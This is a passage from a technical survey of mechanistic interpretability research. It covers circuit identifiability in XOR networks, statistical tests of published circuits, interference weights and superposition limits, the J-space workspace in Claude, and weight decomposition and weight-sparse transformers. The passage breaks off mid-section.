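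These experiments tested joined circuits on another single operation, not two in a row. The model had already learned echo during training, so the joined circuit may have contained enough of the neurons that echo normally uses. Mondorf and colleagues similarly suggest that joining the circuits shifts the activations towards a state the model can already handle. They see the results as evidence of some modularity, but the experiments don't show that a model builds complex operations by combining the circuits for simple ones.

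### Many explanations of one small network

One mechanism can lead to many different circuits, so a difference between two circuits doesn't always mean that the model uses two mechanisms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to test every possible circuit.

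One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000.

An invented neuron shows how one set of activations can have two readings:

| Inputs | Activation | "On" means above 0.25 | "On" means above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | Off | Off |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0.5 | On | Off |
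| 1, 1 | 1 | On | On |

The neuron computes OR with the lower cutoff and AND with the higher one. The choice of cutoff also changes what the neurons in the next layer appear to do, so the possible interpretations multiply.

Méloux and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to place the algorithms' steps in the network. All 159 passed a standard intervention test perfectly, and they included placements of both algorithms.

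As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

These counts exaggerate how many different explanations there are. A working circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a second circuit, so many circuits must be near-duplicates. The criterion for a circuit is also weaker than the tests Wang and colleagues used in 2022, because it requires only that a circuit give the right output, not that it be complete. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

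The result still undermines premise 1, that a circuit researchers find is the mechanism of the behaviour. A perfect score on the usual tests can't establish that a circuit is the mechanism if incompatible explanations get the same score.

### Statistical tests of known circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used stricter tests on six circuits from earlier research:

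- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the model outperforms the circuit (between 40% and 60% of the time).
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the performance of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added.

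| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name task, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the artificial circuits passed every test, but the two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than most random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges.

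A good circuit can fail the strict tests. If it is always slightly worse than the model, it fails equivalence, however small the gap. More seriously, the minimality test can count backups as unnecessary because, unlike Wang and colleagues' version, it doesn't remove other parts first. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the name circuit and 50% of those in the later-year circuit without much loss of faithfulness. These edges may include backups as well as useless ones.

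Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than failing it. A circuit passes when the test finds no clear difference or dependence, and the researchers did not measure how often the tests miss a real one.

### Why discovered circuits vary

Researchers who repeat a search with different prompts often get a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, trace part of this variation to the importance scores given to edges. Even when they measured each edge's effect exactly, it varied greatly between prompts for the same task. Faster methods added estimation error, and applying a cutoff turned small changes in the scores into large changes in the circuit. They recommend repeating every search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits differ. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also treats this instability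 as a core limitation of circuit discovery.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that some of the variation comes from the scoring method. Integrated gradients give equal weight to every point on the path between two inputs, even where the component's activation doesn't change. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path, then rises steadily to 1, and the output is its square. The real effect is 1, but integrated gradients give 0.5, because the gradient averages 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how much the activation changes at that point, which gives 1. With this method, circuits found from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

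Better scoring did not remove the differences between sentence templates. When GPT-2 small chose between singular and plural verbs, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. In one case, the researchers patched in a circuit from one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs.

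Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because the number of templates is unlimited. But a limited number of mechanisms could still handle them all, and in this example many templates fell into the same group. In practice, as they acknowledge, nobody has a principled way to tell in advance which templates will use the same circuit. Models trained to have few non-zero weights did not solve this problem. Their circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did their circuits for different tasks.

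A third kind of variation is mostly harmless. Faithfulness on a single prompt can be far from 1 because the formula divides by the change in the full model's score. If that change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2.

### Does it matter if several explanations fit?

On a pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss in their study of XOR, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the network, so several explanations can be good at once. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, the rival accounts of addition in language models may partly describe the same neurons at different levels of detail.

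The reply works as long as the explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter. The two formulations of mechanics predict the same result in every experiment, but circuits that fit the same prompts may give different predictions on new ones. Researchers can check this by testing each circuit on prompts and interventions that were not used to find it.

Whether a circuit is good enough also depends on its purpose. The mixed circuit for addition and entity binding would suit someone who only wants a smaller network that does both tasks. But disabling addition without affecting entity binding would require knowing which edges belong to which mechanism, and the circuit's high faithfulness score on both tasks doesn't show that.

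## Connections that hold for every input, and interference between them

A network's weights are the same for every input. If researchers could read circuits directly from the weights, they would not have to search again for each new set of prompts or worry that an untested prompt uses a different mechanism. But when features overlap, the weights also include connections that serve no function, and these can be as large as the useful ones.

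### Weights between features

In an attribution graph, one feature can affect another directly through the residual stream, through attention heads that carry its output to another position, or through other features in between. Only the direct route has the same strength on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this strength a virtual weight. For a feature s and a later feature t, it is

V(s,t) = (sum of what s writes to the layers between them) · (direction that t reads)

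Suppose one unit of activation in s adds (2, 1) to a two-dimensional stream, and t reads in the direction (0.5, −0.5). The virtual weight from s to t is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so an activation of 4 in s always adds 2 to the input of t. Even a complete table of these weights would leave out effects through attention heads, which depend on where the heads attend.

Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights between features involved in addition. They kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums they tested, which left 2,931 in their smaller, 18-layer model. Most of the connections made sense given which sums each feature responded to, and together they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. Some features also send a partial result straight to the output. For example, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 directly raises the logits of numbers ending in 5. Almost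 no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers.

Without the restriction to addition, the results were much harder to interpret. One feature in the 18-layer model promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights lead to features with no clear connection to games. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some weight between them, and even two features that are never active together can have a large one. Such a weight has no effect when the model processes the text it normally sees.

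This explains why the restriction helped, but it also makes the result less general. Although the weights are the same for every input, the researchers needed a narrow set of inputs to decide which weights to examine.

They also tried to correct the weights using data on which features are active together:

corrected weight = V(s,t) · average(a_s · a_t) / average(a_t)

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the two features. The fraction is the average activation of s, counting most heavily the moments when t is most active. Three invented connections show what the correction does:

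| Virtual weight | Average activation of s, weighted by t | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (never active together) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |

The correction removes the large but irrelevant weight in the first row. For the feature that promotes games, it left many more connections that made sense, including one to a feature for ultimate frisbee. But it also moves the tiny weight in the last row to the top of the list. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with large corrected values, so the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together, not just on how the network connects them.

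They also acknowledge that the correction handles inhibition badly. If s suppresses t completely, t is zero whenever s is active, so the average of their product in the formula is zero and the connection disappears from the list. The list could therefore miss complete suppression between features such as "known answer" and "can't answer".

### Five features in two dimensions

A small example shows where interference comes from. Suppose a network has to copy five features to its output but has only two dimensions to carry them. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1 and space the arrows 72 degrees apart around a circle. It reads a feature back by measuring how far the stream points along that feature's arrow.

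The effective weight between two features is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. This weight is 1 from each feature to itself, 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two. The task requires no connections between different features, so the 0.31 and −0.81 weights are interference.

A threshold can remove some of the resulting errors. The table shows the outputs for features 1 to 5, numbered around the circle, before and after subtracting 0.31 and setting negative values to zero.

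| Active features | Before the threshold | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the threshold removes all the false signals. The correct output is now too weak, but multiplying all the weights by 1.45 and adjusting the threshold to match would restore it to 1. When two neighbouring features are active, the network identifies the right ones, but their outputs are too strong compared with that of a feature active alone.

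The last row is much worse, because features 1 and 3 are active but the output contains only feature 2. No threshold can fix this, because the arrows for 1 and 3 add up to a shorter arrow in exactly the direction of feature 2. The stream is the same as if feature 2 were weakly active, so later layers compute the same result in both cases.

This arrangement can still be worthwhile if features are rarely active together, because it lets the network represent five features instead of two. If each feature is active on 2% of inputs, independently of the others, the only active features are a pair that cancels out in this way on about one input in 530, counting all such pairs.

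### Telling real weights from interference

The five-feature example is a small case of a toy model that Anthropic researchers had used to study how networks store features:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the features x into fewer dimensions, Wᵀ expands them again, and b sets the thresholds. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat the same model as a set of circuits in superposition, each with the simplest possible task, copying one feature. When they trained such a model with each feature active on a quarter of the inputs, the features settled into the same five-way arrangement.

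To see how interference might look in a larger network, the researchers compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and trained two models from different random starting points. The weights that served a function were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. An earlier Anthropic study found a similar pattern in the weights between features and output words in one-layer language models, which suggests that trained language models contain interference too.

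They also found a possible reason why features that never occur together can have such large weights between them. In a model with two groups of features that were never active together, the weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. A connection between two features does no harm if they are never active together, so training does little to keep it small.

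If interference weights were always small, researchers could simply ignore small weights. In language models, though, the two kinds overlap in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a toy model whose circuits combine several features instead of copying one. They consider two ways to define the difference:

- **Distance from the ideal weight:** compare each weight with the one the network would have if it did not need to compress its features. The difference is interference.
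- **Effect on the loss:** remove each weight and see whether the network's predictions get worse. If they don't, the weight is interference.

The definitions can conflict, as the five-feature example shows. The ideal weight from feature 1 to feature 4 is zero, so the actual weight of −0.81 is interference. But when features 1, 3 and 5 are all active, features 3 and 5 together add 0.62 to feature 4. The −0.81 from feature 1 cancels this, and removing it would cause a false activation. A connection with no function of its own can therefore help by cancelling other interference.

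Both definitions require too much computation for a large model. Olah and colleagues already train transcoders with tens of millions of features and worry that they will eventually need billions. Ten million features have about 100 trillion possible connections, and testing them by ablation would require measuring the loss for each one.

Olah and colleagues therefore tested four more easily computed signs that a weight is real: its size, its average effect, its average effect weighted by how active the target is, and how often it has any effect. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The results were much more promising when they counted important weights more heavily than when they counted all real weights equally. These tests used toy models, and they describe the whole note as preliminary and ask readers to put little confidence in its claims.

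Whether researchers can ignore interference also depends on what they want to know. Interference weights affect the network's output, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. An explanation that left out these weights could miss such failures. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore the weights when checking whether a model's aims match its developers' intentions, but they are not fully convinced. They suggest that whether researchers can ignore interference may be "the pivotal question in whether global mechanistic analysis is possible". They studied single prompts with attribution graphs mainly to avoid this problem.

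Even a perfect list of real connections might not divide neatly into circuits. Suppose two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and a network has to double both. A single weight of 2 is enough. If each feature's circuit had its own weight of 2, the weights would add up to 4 instead of the network's actual 2. This could be a problem for parameter decomposition, which splits the network's weights into a sum of simpler pieces.

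### How many circuits fit in one network

So far, each circuit has needed only one layer. Circuits with several layers interfere more, because each layer receives the previous layer's errors.

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) worked out how to compress many small networks into one large one. They concluded that how many fit depends on the small networks' total number of parameters, not neurons. According to an August 2025 correction to the post, some of the mathematics was wrong. Errors would have grown too quickly from layer to layer, so *Circuits in Superposition 2* presents a new construction.

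Suppose that the large network has D neurons per layer, each small circuit has d, and at most z circuits are active on any input. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the maximum number of circuits is about

T = D² / (z²d²)

For example, if D is 10,000 and d is 10, then 1,000 circuits would fit without superposition. With superposition, the formula gives 10,000 circuits when 10 are active at once, but only about 1,100 when 30 are active, so superposition barely helps in that case.

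Computing with features takes far more room than storing them. The same post estimates that a layer could store about e^(D/8zd)/d features of dimension d if later layers didn't need to compute with them. In the example with ten active, that is about 27,000. Doubling the width to 20,000 neurons would raise the storage limit to about 7 billion but raise the limit on circuits only from 10,000 to 40,000.

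The main source of error is unexpected. Signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones, then return to the active circuits in the next layer as noise. From the second layer onwards, the typical error in an active circuit is around

√((layer − 1) · zTd²/D²)

With 10,000 circuits and ten active, this gives an error of 0.32 in layer 2 and 1 in layer 11, where the noise would be as large as the signal. The error in layer 1 is only about 0.09. One-layer toy models therefore miss the most serious kind of interference, which passes through circuits that should be inactive.

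To control this noise, the construction gives each circuit only a small share of the neurons and uses thresholds to keep inactive circuits from activating. One of the researchers found preliminary evidence that trained networks do something similar. One-layer toy models learned to restrict circuits to a few neurons only when she added noise to their inputs to imitate the effect of earlier layers.

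Other constructions reach different limits because they make different assumptions:

- Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, add layers that correct errors. A network of width d can then imitate a network of logic gates about d^1.5 wide and many layers deep, provided that few gates are active at once.
- Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove both upper and lower limits. To compute m logical operations such as ANDs of two features, a network needs at most about √m · log m neurons, so the number of operations can grow almost with the square of the number of neurons.

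These results show what is possible, but not what networks learn. Even showing that it is possible is hard on a small scale. *Rotations in Superposition* uses a network with hand-set weights to carry out many rotations of two-dimensional inputs. For T circuits of width d in a network of width D, the corrected theory worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004. By that figure, a network must be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit before superposition allows any extra circuits. A network 1,000 times as wide could hold up to 4,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 without superposition.

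The theory also mostly treats circuits as independent. *Circuits in Superposition 2* cautions that the limit might not hold if some circuits use the outputs of others. But circuits in language models often do this, as when one circuit identifies Texas as the state containing Dallas and another uses that output to find the state's capital.

### A shared format for exchanging information

If every pair of circuits exchanged information in its own way, a complete account would have to describe each exchange separately. With 100 circuits that produce information and 100 that use it, that could require 10,000 descriptions. If all the circuits used a common format, researchers would need only 200 descriptions, one for how each circuit writes or reads that format.

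*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) presents evidence for a partial version of such a format. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which specialised brain processes share information through a small common workspace. The researchers take no position on whether language models have experiences.

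Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the stream at the end of the network, both at the same position and at later ones:

J = average(∂ final stream / ∂ stream at this layer)

J is an average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Pushing the residual stream in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. Unlike a virtual weight, J includes the effects of attention and every later layer, but because it is an average, the effect on a particular prompt can differ.

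Only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that such small combinations can produce. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, and it carries meaningful content only from about a third of the way through the layers.

To test whether the model uses these directions, they swapped one concept's direction for another's. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, it answered 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, random swaps of this kind produced the predicted answer 70% of the time.

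Could any representation of a spider have the same effect? To check, the researchers estimated the model's full representation of each intermediate concept from its average activations on other prompts. They split it into a part inside the J-space, usually 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately on 90 prompts:

| What they swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
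| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, while holding the concept's J-space part at its normal value | 6% |

This is good evidence that the J-space matters more for these prompts than its size would suggest. Most of the remainder's effect also depended on later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

The evidence that different processes read the same representation is more mixed. When the model was asked for France's capital, language or continent, replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction made it give China's instead. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, similar swaps produced the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model calculates with small numbers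 outside the J-space or represents them in directions that the lens doesn't capture.

Judging by the network's weights, the J-space also seems to have a special role. MLPs in the middle layers amplify its directions about ten times as much as random ones, but barely amplify the directions that individual neurons write. Some attention heads seem to specialise in carrying J-space directions to other positions. Removing the top 1% of these heads left 67% of the strongest J-space tokens in place at the most affected layers, compared with 86% after removing the same number of random heads. The model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

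Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave it Spanish passages and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it continued writing in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Changing a line's character count in the J-space from the forties to the sixties changed the count the model reported but not where it broke the line. The same information can therefore take different routes through the model, and the researchers have no general way to predict which tasks will use the J-space.

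A list of active concepts also leaves out how they relate to one another, such as whether "eight" describes "spider" or "legs". The lens gives directions only to concepts with a one-token name, and the researchers have not identified what causes information to enter the J-space. They also found no evidence that the rest of the model consists of separate modules. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, regard the findings as a landmark but point out that the J-space's directions share neurons with everything else the model represents, rather than having a dedicated set of units. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicates some of the findings on an openly available model.

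Processes that share a small space can also interfere with each other by competing for room, even if neither uses the other's output. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any time, even counting all the middle layers, and new words displaced older ones. The model also had trouble solving a multi-step arithmetic problem silently while keeping another concept in mind.

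## Two small language models explained through their weights

A part of a network defined by its weights is present on every input, even if it has no effect on most of them. Two teams have used this idea to look for parts that serve a whole language model instead of one task. A team led by Goodfire, an interpretability company, split the weights of a small trained model into about 10,000 simple pieces. Researchers at OpenAI trained new models with nearly all their weights at zero, which leaves far fewer connections to explain.

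### Splitting the weights of a trained model

A transcoder imitates an MLP layer with a different kind of network, so its features don't correspond to particular weights in the original. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a parameter subcomponent. It measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction v and outputs u multiplied by that amount. For example, with v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2), the input (3, 5) gives the output (0, 6). Δ is the remainder, which training keeps small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can also separate circuits in superposition.

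There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. The researchers look for one in which only a few subcomponents matter on any given input and removing the others makes no difference. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) had introduced this goal, but each of its parts took up as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) switched to rank-one matrices and tested them by removing random amounts of the ones that seemed unimportant. Both papers focused mainly on toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that random tests can miss very damaging combinations, so their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the worst ones:

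1. Run the original model on some text and save its activations.
2. Feed the activations to a second network, the predictor, which gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position in the text.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by m = g + (1 − g)·r, where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, it can take any strength from 0 to 1.
4. Choose the values of r in two ways, at random and by searching for values that change the model's output as much as possible.
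5. Adjust the subcomponents and the predictor to keep the output close to the original while making the importances as low as possible.

The predictor is itself a large, unexplained network. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model has. Researchers can check its predictions by ablation, but the predictor doesn't show why a subcomponent matters on a given input.

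Training also penalises subcomponents that matter often, to break up any that combine unrelated functions. The penalty for a subcomponent that matters at n positions is roughly proportional to n · log₂(1 + n), so the penalty for one that matters at 1,000 positions is about 11% larger than the total for two that matter at 500 each.

The penalty can't separate every pair of functions. In the earlier example, two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, and a single weight of 2 doubles both. Suppose we split this weight into a + b, with a for the first feature and b for the second. When only the first feature is active, a + m·b has to equal 2 for every m from 0 to 1, so b must be 0. In some of their decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of subcomponents that served two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along v or against it.

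### Why researchers need to test every combination

Suppose that subcomponent A adds 3 to a logit on some input and subcomponent B subtracts 3.

| What stays on | Change in the logit |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |
| Only A | +3 |
| Only B | −3 |
| A and half of B | +1.5 |

A researcher who removed both together would conclude that neither matters. The stricter rule counts both as important, because removing either one alone changes the output.

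The rule also excludes a kind of fake explanation in which each training text has its own component, built only to reproduce the model's output on that text. If we always kept the matching component and removed the rest, the output would be perfect, but the components would just be a lookup table and would not explain how the model works. This explanation fails once some of the other components stay on, because they disturb the output.

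This affects whether explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of the whole network. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one input and another set explains its output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Circuits found by other methods are not guaranteed to combine this way. In the experiments on string operations, for instance, adding the swap circuit to the reverse circuit made it much worse at reversing.

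However, the rule misses some backups. If either of two subcomponents can produce an answer alone, the predictor can mark one as important and the other as unimportant, because removing any amount of the second has no effect while the first stays on. The subcomponents marked important could therefore fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test.

### Ten thousand subcomponents

The model has four layers with six attention heads each, and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of text, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding or unembedding matrices. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 of them mattered at each position.

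The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents switched on and the remainder Δ left out. "Compute recovered" is the share of the original model's training that it needed to predict text equally well.

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
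| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| All, each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All the subcomponents together almost reproduce the model, but using only the ones that supposedly matter on each input gives worse predictions. The loss is 2.94 instead of 2.71, which means that the probability of the correct next token is typically about 21% lower. That gap is as large as the model's improvement over the last 88% of its training, so the explanation could be missing much of what the model learned then.

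Subcomponents had no clear lead over transcoders when all the methods had the same training objectives. They had seemed better in an initial comparison, with a smaller increase in loss for the same number of active parts. But that comparison favored subcomponents, because Bushnaq and colleagues had trained them to reproduce the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually learn to reproduce each layer separately.

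The number of live subcomponents is a better sign. It hardly changed when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, whereas larger transcoders split their features into narrower ones. We would expect a stable number if the subcomponents reflect the model's own structure, but it doesn't prove that each one is a separate mechanism.

### Searching for damaging combinations

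To test the decomposition, the researchers searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal would most damage the model's predictions. The table shows how far the predictions moved from normal, measured by KL divergence.

| Steps of search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most about 10.8. After 160 steps, the search finds combinations that make the model worse than random guessing, even though the predictor had marked every removed subcomponent as unimportant.

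Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible combination of removals. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add noise of 0.001 to some signal, with a random sign. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a typical total of about 0.1. But if someone removes every circuit with negative noise, the remaining 5,000 or so add up to about 5. That would change the output even if the researchers had identified every circuit correctly.

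They therefore want to detect flaws that affect many inputs without penalising the decomposition for this kind of noise. In the tests above, the search had to use the same strengths for all 128 texts in a batch, which made it harder to exploit noise on a single text. This also makes the failures after 160 steps harder to dismiss as chance.

As a practical standard, they suggest considering removals that researchers might actually perform, such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology. It remains unclear how much robustness is enough for separate explanations to combine into a global one. They suspect their method could achieve substantially more.

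### Attention computations that span several heads

A computation can be spread over several attention heads. Parameter subcomponents can show this because each one can have weights in every head of a layer. In head h, the score that decides how much a position with stream x attends to one with stream y is

score = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c · x) · (u_c · u_d in head h) · (v_d · y) + remainder terms

Here c runs over the subcomponents of the query matrix and d over those of the key matrix. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance between the two positions, so it describes how each pair of subcomponents interacts on any text. Layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) has only 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, or 720 pairs.

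Bushnaq and colleagues examined three kinds of attention in this layer:

- **Attention to recent tokens.** One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent matter at nearly every position and interact most strongly at short distances. Removing their interaction destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had much of it.
- **Attention to punctuation and line breaks.** The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent that responds to commas, brackets and new lines. Different heads look back over different distances.
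- **Attention from verbs such as "is" to "it" or "there".** One query subcomponent interacts with two overlapping key subcomponents. One responds to "it", the other mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The match is crude, and a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

A single head can therefore take part in several computations, each of which can involve several heads. Ablating a whole head would mix the effects of these computations. The heads that attend to recent tokens seem to copy mostly different information from one another, perhaps because one head can't read everything in the stream, but the evidence for this is weak.

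### Predicting "her" after "The princess lost"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced two main paths to this prediction. In the first, subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost". In the second, subcomponents in the MLP layers respond to "lost" and promote pronouns. Removing the attention subcomponent at the end of the first path changes the model's top prediction to "his".

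Six subcomponents are enough to cover these two paths and predict "her". The researchers compared them with a larger set of 150, which they chose to withstand a search for damaging combinations.

| Set | Probability of "her" with only this set on | With the others at random strengths | With the others at the worst strengths found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
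| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The smaller set looks like an excellent explanation on every test but the last. It promotes "her" but does not suppress paths that lead to other words. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects many published circuits, because researchers usually choose a circuit without searching for the worst way to restore the parts outside it. Even the set of 150 is incomplete, and nobody has explained all of it.

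The equivalent graph for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess graph. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six main subcomponents from the prince graph, the model predicted "his". They suggest that male pronouns are the default unless another path overrides them.

Another prompt shows how two effects combine. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Ablating one important MLP subcomponent lowers this to 0.158, ablating another lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. The two separate drops in probability can't add up, because their total is more than 0.547. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32, and the joint drop is 3.22, almost exactly their sum, even though one subcomponent feeds the path that leads to the other. This is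 only one pair on one prompt.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent plays the same role everywhere, changing it should have a predictable effect. The researchers chose one that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its u with a direction that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. A simple rule about colons would not work, because colons also appear in ordinary text.

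The edit had the intended effect, but it also changed other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a model's weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby words less than the manual edit, but did worse across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both measures. The researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy case, since several subcomponents seemed to deal almost exclusively with emoticons.

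### What the decomposition doesn't explain

The decomposition is global in that one fixed set of subcomponents covers nearly all the weights in the attention and MLP layers. However, the researchers have interpreted only a few behaviours in detail, and a list of subcomponents doesn't show how they work together.

The attribution graphs for particular prompts don't fill this gap, because nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone. Doing so would require describing how subcomponents interact at the non-linear steps, such as the neurons in an MLP layer. Early results suggest these interactions are simpler than they could be, but Bushnaq and colleagues consider those results far from definitive.

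The number of possible interactions is also large. The 9,972 live subcomponents form about 50 million pairs, and the 205 that matter at a typical position form 20,910. Many pairs may not interact meaningfully, but premise 4 (that the circuits and their interactions are few enough to describe) depends on how many pairs do interact. The researchers have a method for grouping subcomponents that matter at the same position, which could shorten the description. It can't yet group parts of a circuit that work at different positions, as in an induction head.

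### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train sparse transformers on Python code instead of trying to untangle a finished model. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. Training begins with all the weights in use, and they usually reduce the number gradually over the first half. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They also allow only about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero.

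With so few connections, a neuron can't easily spread one concept across many parts of the residual stream. This should reduce superposition, although some remains.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they froze everything outside the circuit at its average over the training data and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. These circuits are much more detailed than ones made of whole heads, because their parts are single neurons and single channels in the attention heads or the residual stream, and each connection is a single weight.

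### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with one, and likewise for double quotation marks. The sparse model's circuit for this has 12 parts and 9 connections:

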